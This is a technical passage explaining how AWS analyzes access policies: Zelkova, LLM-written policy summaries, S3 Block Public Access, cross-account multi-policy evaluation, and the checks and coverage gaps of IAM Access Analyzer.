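| Findings as a share of possible findings | at most half for 85% of policies, at most a fifth for 64% |
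| Queries as a share of possible findings | median 22% |
| Policies that required a search of every possible finding | 15% |
| Time per finding | under 430 milliseconds, except for one policy at 2,267 |

The worst case, where the algorithm behaves as it does on X, therefore occurs but is uncommon. The first row is harder to interpret because a fifth of 20 possible findings is a list of four, which anyone can review, but a fifth of 1,000 is a list of 200. The study also didn't test the reason for changing the question, which was that people would judge findings more accurately than they judge policies.

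### Summaries written by a language model

Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Exploring Large Language Models for Access Control Policy Synthesis and Summarization*, take a different route to a readable summary. Their tool, PolicySummarizer, describes which resources a policy allows people to use. It first builds a finite automaton that accepts exactly the allowed resource names, and converts it into a regular expression. This expression is exact but usually unreadable. For a policy that shares a musician's songs and lyrics, it is a long tangle of single characters. The tool therefore draws random samples of allowed names and asks a language model to write a simpler expression that fits them. For the musician's policy, the model's answer was easy to read and exactly right:

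(mp3s/A1/.\*\\.mp3) | (lyrics/A1/.\*\\.txt)

A model can get this wrong, so the tool measures how similar the two expressions are. It counts the names that both accept and divides by the number that at least one accepts. A score of 1 means they accept the same names of up to 100 characters. If the score is below the user's threshold, the tool returns the exact expression instead. On 41 policies from AWS user forums, with 1,000 sample names per policy, the average score was 0.89 and the average time was 18.6 seconds. When the samples came from Z3 instead of the automaton, the average score was 0.32.

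The model can discover a pattern in the allowed names, whereas Access Analyzer's findings can use only values that the policy mentions. But the similarity score treats a missed access the same as a false alarm, so a summary with a score of 0.89 may leave out some of the allowed names. Even a score very close to 1 can hide an important omission. For example, a policy might allow everything under reports/ and also the file payroll.csv, while the summary mentions only reports/. There are 95 printable characters, so about 95⁹² names of up to 100 characters begin with reports/. Leaving out payroll.csv therefore has no visible effect on the score, even though it may be the most important file.

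### What counts as public?

AWS can also spare users from writing a specification by writing one itself for a requirement that nearly everybody shares. S3 Block Public Access does this for the requirement that strangers can't use a bucket. AWS has switched it on for all new buckets since April 2023.

The hard part is defining "public" without asking customers whom they trust. AWS's *Understanding S3 Block Public Access* explains that the check works out which trusted entities the policy names, then tests whether the policy allows access to anyone else. This would be circular if naming anything made it trusted, so only certain kinds of value count, such as an account number, which identifies an account that somebody owns and controls. The first name "Andrew" doesn't count because nobody controls who is called Andrew. A policy can still allow access to every Andrew in a particular account without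 being public, because access is limited to that account.

The number of people with access is therefore irrelevant. A policy that admits everyone in organization o-12345678 isn't public, even if the organization has hundreds of thousands of users. On the other hand, AWS gives an example of a policy that looks very strict and is public. It requires the user to:

- have the user name Alice
- have the department label "finance"
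- belong to some organization
- log in with a second factor
- use an encrypted connection
- connect from the private address 10.20.30.40.

A stranger can meet all these requirements by creating a user called Alice in their own account, adding the label, setting up an organization, and giving a machine on their private network the right address.

AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage* lists the kinds of value that can keep a policy from being public, including principals, accounts, networks and address ranges. The value has to be fixed. A policy that allows requests from vpc-91237329 isn't public, but one that allows requests from vpc-\* is, because anyone can create a network whose ID matches the pattern.

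Deny statements also affect whether a policy is public. If one statement allows everyone and another denies everyone outside o-12345678, the policy isn't public. Working this out in general requires Zelkova's kind of reasoning, but sending every policy to a solver would be too slow. *Block Public Access* (Bouchet, Cook and colleagues, 2020) describes how the tool first computes a much smaller policy that contains only the untrusted accesses. This smaller policy is usually enough to show that the original isn't public, without calling a solver. If solvers are needed and all of them time out, AWS treats the bucket as public to keep the check sound.

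The result is still a single yes or no for the whole policy, so one statement can affect the access that others grant. Suppose a bucket policy has three statements, one allowing CloudTrail (an AWS service that logs activity), one allowing Account-2, and one allowing everybody. The third statement makes the policy public, so if the RestrictPublicBuckets setting is on, S3 limits the bucket to AWS services and authorized users in the owner's account. Account-2 loses its access until the owner deletes the third statement, even though the statement that names Account-2 is harmless.

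Showing that a policy is not public also falls far short of showing that it is correct. If an administrator mistypes an account number and shares a bucket with a stranger's account, the check treats that account as trusted. Access Analyzer would list the account as a finding, so the administrator could notice the mistake. Both methods originally examined one policy at a time, although Barnett and colleagues say that tools built on Zelkova can now be extended to several.

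### Why AWS has to count addresses

This definition of trust is hard to apply to address ranges. A company may own all of 19.0.0.0/8, which has 2²⁴ addresses. If the check treated each address as a separate trusted entity, a policy for that one company would look public. If it trusted every fixed range, it would accept a policy that lists all 256 ranges of this size, which opens the bucket to the entire internet.

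Accounts don't cause this problem, because any list in a policy covers only a tiny fraction of the 10¹² possible account numbers. There are far fewer IPv4 addresses, so a short list of ranges can cover a large share of them. D'Antoni and colleagues say that AWS chose the limit of 2²⁴ addresses after talking to customers.

The check has to count addresses rather than requests. An address counts once if the policy allows at least one request from it, however many people and files the policy mentions. This is why the method is called projective: it ignores every part of a request except the address. Suppose a policy lets Ann and Ben read a bucket, each from one range:

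| Ann's range | Ben's range | Addresses with access | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30.0.0.0/8 | 30.0.0.0/8 | 16,777,216 | no |
| 30.0.0.0/8 | 31.0.0.0/8 | 33,554,432 | yes |

The total in the first row equals the limit but doesn't exceed it. Anyone relying on AWS's user guide could easily miss the case in the second row, because the guide warns only about ranges "broader than /8". Neither range in that row is broader than /8, but together they exceed the limit.

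The total comes from adding up the sizes of the address groups that have access, as described earlier. One of Zelkova's solvers, NFA2SAT, can't do arithmetic while it reasons about text. D'Antoni and colleagues therefore designed a second version that does the arithmetic before calling a solver. It finds the smallest combinations of groups that would exceed the limit. In the earlier example with Alice and Bob, two combinations are enough to exceed the limit:

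- 20.0.0.0/7 on its own
- 14.0.0.0/8 and 15.0.0.0/8 together.

The solver then only has to check whether the policy allows access from every group in at least one of these combinations. The policy does, because Bob has access from 20.0.0.0/7.

The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of groups. With n groups of equal size and a limit of half the total, there are roughly as many combinations as ways to choose half of the groups. In practice, though, there are very few groups. In the test on 700,000 policies, removing the trusted statements settled about two thirds of the policies before any counting, and the rest had 1.1 groups on average and at most nine. The version with arithmetic timed out on 13 policies, and the version without it timed out on seven. NFA2SAT, which only the version without arithmetic can use, was the fastest solver for 15% of the policies.

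## How are several policies combined into one answer?

Zelkova's formula describes a single policy, but the engine usually applies several policies to the same request. Barnett and colleagues use a small example to show why analyzing each policy separately and joining the answers with "and" or "or" fails. They also describe IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, the tool AWS built instead.

### Ace and the photo bucket

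Ace is a role in account 111. Somebody using it wants to read a file in the bucket Photo, which belongs to account 222. AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic* calls 111 the trusted account and 222 the trusting account. The engine evaluates such a request once in each account and grants it only if both evaluations allow it. Barnett and colleagues consider three cases:

- **Case A.** Photo's bucket policy allows account 111 to read files, but Ace has no identity-based policy. The engine denies the request because nobody in account 111 has given Ace permission.
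- **Case B.** Ace's identity-based policy allows it to read files in Photo, but Photo has no bucket policy. The engine denies the request because account 222 has not shared the bucket.
- **Case C.** Both policies exist. The engine grants the request, even though the bucket policy mentions only account 111 and not Ace.

Case C works through delegation. According to AWS, a resource-based policy that lists an account as its principal delegates authority to that account, and an administrator there must then grant access to particular users or roles. The owner of Photo therefore doesn't need to know who works in account 111.

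Cases A and B suggest that the request needs an allow from both policies. But Zelkova's formula for the bucket policy requires p = 111, and the principal in the request is 111/Ace. These are different texts, so the bucket policy on its own doesn't allow Ace's request in any of the three cases:

| Case | Ace's policy allows Ace? | Photo's policy allows Ace? | Joined with "and" | Joined with "or" | Engine |
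|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | denied | denied | denied |
| B | yes | no | denied | granted | denied |
| C | yes | no | denied | granted | granted |

Cases B and C have the same pair of answers but different outcomes, so no rule that uses only those two answers can be right about both. The "and" rule's error is dangerous because an audit based on it would report that Ace can't read the photos in case C, when in fact Ace can.

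A yes-or-no answer also doesn't distinguish a policy that denies a request from one that merely doesn't allow it. Suppose a role and a resource are in the same account, and the resource-based policy allows the role's request. If the role's identity-based policy explicitly denies the request, the engine denies it. If the identity-based policy has no matching statement, the engine normally grants the request. Zelkova's answer for the identity-based policy is "no" in both cases.

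### The authorization algorithm

AWS keeps the engine's code secret, but Barnett and colleagues give a simplified version of the part that handles Ace's request. It evaluates each policy for a stated principal and returns allow, explicit deny or, if nothing matched, implicit deny.

1. Evaluate the bucket policy for account 111, the bucket policy for Ace, and Ace's identity-based policy for Ace. If any of the three gives an explicit deny, deny the request.
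2. Set *delegated* to true if the bucket policy allows account 111.
3. Set *trusting* to true if the bucket policy allows Ace.
4. Set *trusted* to true if Ace's identity-based policy allows Ace.
5. Grant the request if trusted ∧ (trusting ∨ delegated) is true.

The algorithm evaluates the bucket policy twice, and this gives it the information that the simple rules lacked:

| Case | trusted | trusting | delegated | Result |
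|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | false | false | true | denied |
| B | true | false | false | denied |
| C | true | false | true | granted |

The first step checks for denies against the account as well as the role because a deny against an account applies to everybody in it. AWS's *Examples of policies for delegating access* describes a bucket policy that denies access to another account, and no identity-based policy in that account can restore it. If the algorithm checked only for denies against Ace, it would miss this deny, just as Zelkova misses the allow for account 111 in case C.

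### What an account can pass on

Since the final step requires both accounts to allow the request, an account can't pass on more access than it received. In one of AWS's examples, a queue policy allows a second account to send and receive messages between noon and 3 p.m. on November 30, 2014. An administrator in the second account allows a group to perform every queue action at any time. The group can still only send and receive messages, and only during those three hours.

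An account's administrator can also give users less access than the account was granted. AWS's *Cross account resource access in IAM* (2025) describes a bucket policy that gives AccountB full access to the files in BucketA. The administrator of AccountB gives User2 read-only access and User1 none, so User2 can view the files but not change them, and User1 can't do either. The owner of BucketA doesn't control this choice and, from the bucket policy alone, has to assume that any user or role in AccountB might get full access.

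Access can also grow without any change to the account that uses it. If User2's policy allowed full access to all resources in all accounts, User2 would automatically get access to everything anyone later shared with AccountB. An analysis of User2's permissions is therefore valid only for the policies it included, some of which belong to other people.

### Modeling the engine in a small language

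To reason about all requests at once, a solver needs the algorithm as a formula. Barnett and colleagues rejected two obvious starting points for that formula, the engine's code and its documentation. The code is written to handle about a billion authorizations a second, so a direct translation would be hard for people and solvers to analyze. The documentation is easier to read, but its structure differs too much from the code's for anyone to compare a model based on it with the code line by line.

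IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer uses a small language designed for this purpose. Each line of a program in it should correspond to a line of the engine's code. Zelkova still translates the individual policies, and the program describes how to combine them. Its central predicate is:

EvalCtx(context, policy, outcome)

The context consists of a principal, an action and a resource, plus the condition values that the example leaves out. The predicate is true if the policy gives the stated outcome in that context. The program for case C calls it three times:

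- allowI = EvalCtx({111/Ace, a, r}, Ace's policy, ALLOW)
- allowR = EvalCtx({111/Ace, a, r}, Photo's policy, ALLOW)
- allowDelegateR = (the requester is a role or a user) ∧ EvalCtx({111, a, r}, Photo's policy, ALLOW)
- result = allowI ∧ (allowR ∨ allowDelegateR)

The program evaluates Photo's policy once with the role as the principal and once with its account. (It leaves out the check for denies, which doesn't matter here because neither policy contains one.) The action a and the resource r remain unknown. When IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer replaces each call with Zelkova's formula, the result is:

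(111/Ace = 111/Ace ∧ a = getObject ∧ r matches Photo/\*) ∧ [(111/Ace = 111 ∧ a = getObject ∧ r matches \*) ∨ (111 = 111 ∧ a = getObject ∧ r matches \*)]

The comparisons between fixed texts are simply true or false, and every text matches \*. That leaves:

(a = getObject ∧ r matches Photo/\*) ∧ [false ∨ a = getObject]

This simplifies to:

a = getObject ∧ r matches Photo/\*

So Ace's effective permission is to read any file in Photo. To check whether Ace can delete a photo, the solver adds a = deleteObject, which contradicts a = getObject, so the answer is no. Case A has no identity-based policy, so the part before the square brackets is false. Case B has no bucket policy, so the part inside them is false. In both cases the whole formula is false, and Ace can do nothing in Photo.

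All the calls have to share the same a and r. Suppose Ace's policy allowed only reading and Photo's policy allowed only uploading. Each policy would allow some request, so two separate searches would both succeed, but no single request would satisfy both. With shared unknowns, the solver has to find one action and one file that satisfy all the policies.

Real programs are longer. The principal can also be an unknown, so the solver must derive the account from the text of the principal's name. The right delegation path depends on the type of principal, so the tool generates a branch for each type, such as users, roles and role sessions. A principal gets a session when it takes on a role, and the session's permissions can come through the role as well as the account. A predicate on the principal's type disables the branches that don't apply.

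IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer keeps the formulas small by comparing constants in advance, storing each policy's translation for reuse, and removing resource-based and RCP statements that can't affect the requesting principal.

### If Ace and Photo shared an account

Within one account, an allow in either policy is enough, as with Carlos's bucket earlier. AWS calls the result the union of the two policies' permissions. If Photo were in account 111, two of the four combinations below would have a different result:

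| Ace's policy | Photo's policy | Photo in account 111 | Photo in account 222 |
|---|---|---|---|
| allows | allows Ace | granted | granted |
| allows | no match | granted | denied |
| no match | allows Ace | granted | denied |
| allows | denies Ace | denied | denied |

An auditor who reads only identity-based policies will miss some access within an account, because a bucket policy can grant access by itself. Across accounts, the auditor will also see grants that have no effect because no policy in the other account allows the access.

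If a bucket policy allows everybody, users and roles in the bucket's own account need no other permission, according to AWS, but those in other accounts also need an identity-based policy that allows the request. Anonymous visitors have no identity-based policies, and they need only the bucket policy to gain access.

The union rule has exceptions. AWS says that a role's trust policy and the policy on an encryption key must explicitly allow the principal, even within one account, and that some other services may require this too. For example, a user whose identity-based policy allows them to assume every role still can't assume a role whose trust policy leaves them out. An analyzer must therefore identify which service a resource belongs to before combining the policies with "and" or "or".

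A role can also give access across accounts. If Ace took on a role in account 222, its later requests would come from inside that account and follow the same-account rule. The formula above covers only single requests, so it doesn't include access gained this way.

### How organization-level policies narrow the result

An organization-level policy can only remove requests from the result, so the formula joins it to the rest with "and". The difficulty is knowing which ones apply. An SCP follows the principal and an RCP follows the resource. If accounts 111 and 222 belong to different organizations, a policy that blocks reading files has these effects on Ace's request:

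| Policy that blocks reading | Applied to account 111 (Ace) | Applied to account 222 (Photo) |
|---|---|---|
| SCP | Ace loses access | no effect on Ace |
| RCP | no effect on Photo | Ace loses access |

The AWS pages *Service control policies (SCPs)* and *Resource control policies (RCPs)* both illustrate this using a bucket shared with an outside account. One sentence on the RCP page says that the RCPs of the caller's account apply, but that contradicts the page's example and its definition of an applicable RCP.

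The difference between SCPs and RCPs matters when an organization wants to enforce a rule on everyone. AWS gives the example of a ban on unencrypted uploads. An SCP would enforce the ban only on the organization's own users, while an RCP would also enforce it on outside vendors who upload files to the organization's buckets.

Customers can attach these policies to a whole organization, a unit within it, or a single account. A request has to pass the policies at every level above the account. An SCP can block an action by denying it or by leaving it out of the list of allowed actions. An RCP can block an action only by denying it, because AWS automatically attaches a policy that allows everything and doesn't let customers remove it.

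SCPs don't limit users and roles in the organization's management account, and RCPs don't protect that account's resources. Neither type limits service-linked roles, which AWS services use to act on a customer's behalf. RCPs also apply only to the 25 services that AWS lists. An analyzer that overlooked these exemptions would report access as blocked when it is allowed.

Putting the pieces together, and writing each policy's name for "this policy allows the request", the rule for Ace across accounts is roughly:

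SCP of 111 ∧ boundary ∧ Ace's policy ∧ RCP of 222 ∧ (Photo's policy for Ace ∨ Photo's policy for 111)

A cap that doesn't exist counts as an allow, and an explicit deny in any of the policies overrides everything.

### When a permissions boundary doesn't apply

Permissions boundaries are less regular. A boundary caps everything that identity-based policies grant, but according to AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*, it doesn't always limit access that comes from a resource-based policy in the same account. The effect depends on whom that policy lists as its principal:

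| Resource-based policy allows | Boundary doesn't mention the action | Boundary denies the action |
|---|---|---|
| a user | granted | denied |
| a role | denied | denied |
| one session of a role | granted | denied |

In AWS's example, a user called Nikhil has a boundary that denies access to a bucket of logs and doesn't mention Secrets Manager, a service that stores passwords and keys. Because of this denial, a bucket policy that allows Nikhil to upload to the log bucket has no effect. But Nikhil can read a secret if the policy on that secret allows it, even though the boundary never allows this.

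The order in which the engine works explains the exception. According to AWS, it first looks for denies in all the policies, then checks RCPs, SCPs, resource-based policies, identity-based policies, boundaries and session policies, in that order. An allow for a user in a resource-based policy can end the evaluation before the engine reaches the boundary. An allow for a role doesn't. Leaving session policies aside, this gives two formulas for access within one account:

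- User: SCP ∧ RCP ∧ (resource-based ∨ (identity-based ∧ boundary))
- Role: SCP ∧ RCP ∧ boundary ∧ (resource-based ∨ identity-based)

The SCP and RCP stay outside the brackets in both, so an organization that wants a limit without this exception can use one of them instead of a boundary.

Two ways of identifying the same role in a bucket policy can give different results. If the policy lists the role as its principal, the role's permissions boundary limits the access. If the policy lists everybody as its principal and adds a condition that the requester's role must be that one, the boundary has no effect unless it contains an explicit deny.

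A boundary can also take away access that it appears to allow. A resource-based policy can use the NotPrincipal element to deny access to everyone except certain principals. AWS warns that such a deny always applies to users and roles with a boundary, even those the policy exempts. Adding a boundary could therefore lock out an exempt user, even if the boundary allows every action. AWS recommends writing the exemption as a condition instead.

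### Speed, and a comparison with the older method

IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer is an internal AWS service that handles about two million requests a week and can receive more than a million in a single day. On a random sample of one million requests from several services, Barnett and colleagues measured a median response time of 182 milliseconds, and 99% of requests took at most 349 milliseconds. These times can't be fairly compared with Zelkova's from 2018, which were for different questions about single policies.

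A better comparison comes from an internal security tool that already analyzed several policies together. Its developers had built their own way of merging policies into one before sending them to Zelkova, with shortcuts that made the formulas easier to solve. Barnett and colleagues ran 3,819 of the tool's requests through both methods:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Requests with different answers | none |
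| Extra time with IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, on average | about 100 milliseconds (a factor of 1.31) |
| Extra time for 99% of requests | at most 332 milliseconds (a factor of 1.87) |

The agreement is reassuring but covers the easier part of the problem. All 3,819 requests involved identity-based policies and SCPs, which must both allow a request. None involved a resource-based policy, so they could not test the delegation in case C.

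The security tool still switched to the slower method because tests had compared the new model with the engine's actual decisions, while the older way of combining policies relied on its developers' reading of the rules. The switch also let the tool include resource-based policies.

### What Amazon uses it for

The security tool protects highly sensitive customer data, such as payment and health records. It regularly queries IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer to find which principals can access this data, given their identity-based policies, the policies on the data itself, and any organization-level policies. Only a few applications should have access, so any other principal in the results is a possible security risk.

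Another tool checks changes to SCPs before they take effect, because one edit can change what every principal in a large part of an organization can do. It checks the proposed SCPs together with principals' identity-based policies to verify that the change doesn't allow access that should never exist and that applications keep the permissions they need. The first condition is an upper bound on the combined permissions, and the second is a lower bound. Checking the SCPs alone couldn't establish the lower bound, because an SCP that allows an action doesn't grant it to anyone.

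The remaining use involves services that set things up in a customer's account, for example by creating resources there. Such a service assumes a role with the necessary permissions, but an unexpected SCP or resource-based policy can still make the setup fail. One service now sends all the relevant policies to IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer beforehand and checks that each action it needs is allowed. If an action isn't allowed, the service can help the customer find the policy responsible before setup starts.

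Different errors matter for the audit and the setup check. If the model allowed slightly more than the engine does, the audit would produce some false alarms but miss nothing, while the setup check would wrongly predict that some actions would succeed. A model that serves both purposes has to match the engine exactly, and Barnett and colleagues set out to build one that does.

The audit also needs a list of principals, which takes more than one yes-or-no check. *Efficient Enumeration of Cloud Access Permissions* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2026) addresses this listing problem. In June 2025, AWS (2025) announced that IAM Access Analyzer could identify all users and roles in an organization with access to selected storage buckets and databases, based on identity-based policies, resource-based policies, SCPs and RCPs.

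## What does IAM Access Analyzer check, and which resources does it leave out?

The list of users and roles that AWS introduced in June 2025 is one of several functions of IAM Access Analyzer. They answer different questions, and not all of them use a solver:

| Function | Input | Question |
|---|---|---|
| External access findings | policies on the resources in one region | Who outside the zone of trust can use these resources? |
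| Internal access findings | selected resources, and all policies in the account or organization | Which users and roles inside can use them? |
| Unused access findings | records of past activity | Which roles, credentials and permissions has nobody used lately? |
| Access preview | a proposed configuration for one resource | Which external access findings would it cause? |
| New-access check | two versions of a policy | Does the new version allow anything that the old one doesn't? |
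| Specified-access check | a policy and a list of actions or resources | Does the policy allow any of them? |
| Public-access check | a resource-based policy | Does it let in the public? |

The service also checks policies for grammar mistakes and departures from good practice. AWS offers a tool that writes a policy for a role from the role's activity logs.

External access findings are free. According to the software vendor C1, unused access findings cost $0.20 per user or role per month, and each custom policy check (AWS's term for the last three functions in the table) costs $0.002. An organization with 850 users and roles, an example from AWS's pricing page, would therefore pay about $170 a month for unused access findings. The price of internal access findings depends on the number of resources. AWS's uptime commitment lists the three paid features but not external findings.

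### Access from outside and from inside

An external access analyzer reports resources whose policies allow access from outside the zone of trust, which is the account or organization that it treats as internal. It counts any sharing within the zone as safe, according to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings*. Suppose the university's computer science department and its library have separate accounts in one organization, and the department's bucket cs240 is open to a library role. The analyzer reports the library's access as external if the zone is the department's account, but not if the zone is the whole organization.

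For internal access, an administrator selects resources and the analyzer lists the users and roles within the zone that can use them. AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* explains that the analyzer evaluates all the applicable policies together, including permissions boundaries. The analyzer can therefore find a role in the department's account whose access to cs240 comes only from the role's own policy.

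AWS describes the two kinds of finding together as a comprehensive analysis of all possible access to a resource, provided that both analyzers have the same zone of trust. The library role shows why the zones have to match:

| Zone of the external analyzer | Zone of the internal analyzer | Finding about the library role |
|---|---|---|
| department's account | department's account | external |
| organization | organization | internal |
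| department's account | organization | both |
| organization | department's account | none |

In the last row, the external analyzer treats the library as internal, while the internal analyzer covers only users and roles in the department's account. This can easily happen if a central team runs the external analyzer and a department adds its own internal one, because, according to AWS, a member account can choose only itself as the zone for internal analysis.

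### Permissions that nobody uses

To find unused access, an administrator chooses a number of days. The analyzer then reports roles, passwords and access keys that nobody used in that time, as well as permissions that an active role didn't use. The findings don't show whether a permission is necessary. The analyzer would report a role for restoring data after a disaster, which might go unused for years, and it counts a permission as used even when an attacker is the one using it.

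The records show whether a role used each service, but they list the individual actions it took for only some services. If a service's actions aren't listed, a role that only reads from it gets no finding for its unused permission to delete. The analyzer also works out a role's permissions from its identity-based policies, so it can't report unused access that comes only from a bucket policy.

One analyzer covers all regions, so a second one in another region would only add cost. In May 2026, AWS added detection of unused permissions, roles and credentials to Security Hub, its console for security alerts (AWS, 2026).

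### Checks before a policy takes effect

An access preview shows an administrator the external access findings that a proposed resource configuration would cause. AWS's *Previewing access with IAM Access Analyzer APIs* explains that the service marks each finding as new, changed or unchanged. For example, a change from "active" to "resolved" means the edit would remove the access. The guide lists five resource types, but the API accepts 14, according to AWS's *create_access_preview*.

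A preview can raise false alarms for two reasons. It works only with an analyzer whose zone is a single account, so it reports sharing with other accounts in the same organization as external. It also treats Block Public Access as off for a new bucket unless the administrator specifies otherwise, although AWS turns this protection on for new buckets. A bucket policy that allows everyone would therefore look public in the preview, even if the real bucket would block public access.

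The custom policy checks need only the text of a policy, and each returns PASS or FAIL:

- The new-access check compares a policy with an older version or with a reference policy. It passes if the new policy implies the other one, in the sense explained earlier.
- The specified-access check passes if the policy allows none of the listed actions on any of the listed resources.
- The public-access check passes if a resource-based policy doesn't allow public access.

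AWS announced the original checks in *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023), then added the public-access check and the option to list critical resources (AWS, 2024).

According to AWS's *CheckAccessNotGranted*, PASS means the policy doesn't allow the specified access, while FAIL means it might. The other two checks follow the same convention, so a company that rejects every policy with a FAIL may turn down some harmless ones.

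### A check inside a deployment pipeline

AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* shows how to run the checks automatically. Developers keep their policies in a code repository. When a developer proposes a change, a pipeline checks the new policy before anyone merges it.

The security team first sets two requirements. One is a reference policy that allows everything except the action iam:PassRole on roles in the folder my-sensitive-roles. This action lets a principal hand a role to an AWS service, such as a virtual machine, which then uses the role's permissions. The other requirement is that no policy may allow dynamodb:DeleteTable, which deletes a database table.

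The reference policy plays the same part as the boundary policy described earlier. If N is the new policy and R is the reference policy, the formulas are:

- R: ¬(a = PassRole ∧ r is in my-sensitive-roles)
- N ∧ ¬R: N ∧ a = PassRole ∧ r is in my-sensitive-roles

The two negations cancel out, so the solver only has to look for a request to pass a sensitive role. This is why a reference policy usually allows nearly everything and then denies dangerous requests, so the team doesn't need to list what developers may do.

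In AWS's example, the original policy passes both checks. The developer then adds the action dynamodb:Delete\* and changes the policy so that it allows passing my-custom-admin-role, which is in the sensitive folder. Both checks now fail:

| Check | Request that breaks the rule |
|---|---|
| New access | pass the role my-custom-admin-role |
| Specified access | delete a table, because dynamodb:Delete\* includes dynamodb:DeleteTable |

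A text search for "dynamodb:DeleteTable" would have missed the second problem. The pipeline posts the results as a comment on the proposed change and deploys a policy only if the checks succeed. AWS also lets developers run the checks in their code editor before they propose a change.

A PASS covers only one policy, so other policies might still grant the same access. But if every identity-based and resource-based policy passes the check for dynamodb:DeleteTable, no user or role can delete a table with a single request, because SCPs, RCPs and permissions boundaries never add access.

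This doesn't work for a lower bound, because an SCP may block an action that another policy allows. Separate checks also can't protect against changes made outside the pipeline, such as an administrator's edit in the AWS console.

### Which resources the findings cover

AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer supported resource types for external and internal access* lists 15 types of resource for external findings and six for internal ones:

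| Resource type | What it is | External | Internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 buckets | file storage | yes | yes |
| S3 directory buckets | faster storage, organized in directories | yes | yes |
| DynamoDB tables | database tables | yes | yes |
| DynamoDB streams | records of changes to those tables | yes | yes |
| RDS database snapshots | backups of databases | yes | yes |
| RDS cluster snapshots | backups of database clusters | yes | yes |
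| IAM roles | identities that a permitted principal can take on | yes | no |
| KMS keys | encryption keys | yes | no |
| Secrets Manager secrets | passwords and other credentials | yes | no |
| Lambda functions and layers | programs that run on demand, and their shared code | yes | no |
| SQS queues | message queues | yes | no |
| SNS topics | channels that send messages to subscribers | yes | no |
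| EBS volume snapshots | copies of virtual disks | yes | no |
| ECR repositories | packaged software | yes | no |
| EFS file systems | file systems that several machines share | yes | no |

The coverage doesn't seem to have grown recently. AWS's *InternalAccessAnalysisRuleCriteria* lists the same six resource types for internal access. AWS's log of changes to the permissions that the analyzer uses to read customers' configurations was last updated in July 2026, but the analyzer itself has gained no permissions since May 2025. Of the announcements from AWS's December 2026 conference, KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* highlights only those about AI agents and spending on AI models.

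The difference between the last two columns matters most for secrets and encryption keys. Suppose every role in the university's organization can read the password to the student records database. An external analyzer for the whole organization reports nothing, because these roles are inside its zone of trust. An internal analyzer reports nothing either, because it doesn't cover secrets. An external analyzer for the account that owns the secret would report access from the other accounts, but no analyzer would list the roles in the same account.

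Access Analyzer produces no external or internal findings for resource types outside the table. Its public-access check still accepts some of them, including Kinesis data streams, OpenSearch search databases and backup vaults. AWS's *CheckNoPublicAccess* lists 26 types that the check accepts in total. A pipeline can therefore stop a developer from deploying a public data stream, but if somebody later makes the stream public by hand, Access Analyzer won't produce a finding.

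### Gaps that hide access

Even for the resource types in the table, the documentation describes several kinds of access that the analyzer doesn't report:

| Gap | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|
| An external or internal analyzer covers one region. | A company with an analyzer only in Virginia doesn't learn about a public bucket in Frankfurt. |
| Findings leave out AWS services as principals. | A bucket may accept data that a service delivers for a stranger. |
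| For Lambda, the analyzer reads policies on functions and layers, but not on aliases or specific versions. | An outside account may be able to run a function through an alias. |
| For RDS, the analyzer reads the sharing settings of snapshots only. | A database may be open to outsiders while its backups are private. |
| Internal findings aren't available to organizations with more than 70,000 users and roles. | The organization gets no list of who inside has access. |

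Access Analyzer produces no finding when a policy allows only an AWS service, but such a policy can still give outsiders access because AWS services act for all customers. Suppose a bucket policy lets the logging service CloudTrail deliver logs without restricting whose logs they are. Another customer could then have CloudTrail deliver logs to this bucket. This gap is easy to overlook because a policy that allows only an AWS service looks safe.

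The Lambda gap arises because customers can publish several numbered versions of a function and use an alias, such as "live", to name the current one. Each version or alias can have its own resource-based policy. If a developer allows an outside company to run "live", the permission is in the alias's policy and the analyzer doesn't report it. The analyzer would have reported a finding if the developer had put the permission on the function itself, which has much the same effect.

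The analyzer also leaves out database clusters that a customer shares with other accounts through AWS's Resource Access Manager. It treats the ability to export a database snapshot, for example to an S3 bucket, as trusted access, so someone who checks only the snapshot's findings could miss a way for its data to leave.

The 70,000 limit affects the organizations that probably need the analysis most, since they have the most policies to combine. Single-account analyzers can't replace an organization-wide one, because each considers only the users and roles in its own account. None of them would report the library role that has access to cs240.

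The analyzer does report other failures. In one of AWS's examples, an encryption key's policy allows only the role Admin, so the analyzer can't read the policy and shows an "access denied" error in the list of findings. The error means that the analyzer can't determine who has access to the key, and it goes away when the administrator lets the analyzer read the policy. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer filter keys* also lists one value for an SCP that the analyzer failed to evaluate and another for an RCP.

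### Gaps that cause false alarms

Other gaps make the analyzer report access that the engine would deny. The main one is that it can't inspect external accounts. If it reports that account 111122223333 can read a bucket, it hasn't checked whether that account has any users or whether an SCP there blocks the access. The other account also has to allow the request, as the example of Ace and the photo bucket showed, so possibly nobody can use the access today.

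AWS says this protects the other customer's privacy, and that the resource's owner should know about potential access even if nobody can use it yet. The second reason is good because the other account's administrator can create a suitable role at any time without telling the owner.

The same limitation means that a correct finding can understate the danger. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) describes an attack that used credentials from an AWS account associated with Qubole, a software vendor. Qubole's customers had created roles that trusted this account. Between October 14 and October 26, 2026, the attacker assumed these roles in several customers' accounts, collected secrets and accessed files in S3. An external access analyzer would list such a role as open to Qubole's account. But a customer who had set up the integration on purpose would have had good reason to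 archive the finding, and the finding would not have changed when the attack began.

The analyzer can also raise false alarms because it considers only certain condition keys, mainly those that outsiders can't directly influence. It is right to ignore a condition such as the department label "finance", which any stranger can meet, but it raises a false alarm when it ignores a condition that does keep people out. It may ignore time conditions, since they aren't among the examples AWS gives of the keys it considers. If so, it would still report the queue that was open for three hours in November 2014.

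To ignore a condition without missing any access, an analyzer has to assume that a request might meet the condition in an allow statement and might not meet it in a deny statement. Suppose a policy allows everyone and then denies requests with the label "finance". An analyzer that deleted the condition from the deny statement would conclude that the policy denies everyone, and it would miss that anyone can still get access with a request that lacks the label.

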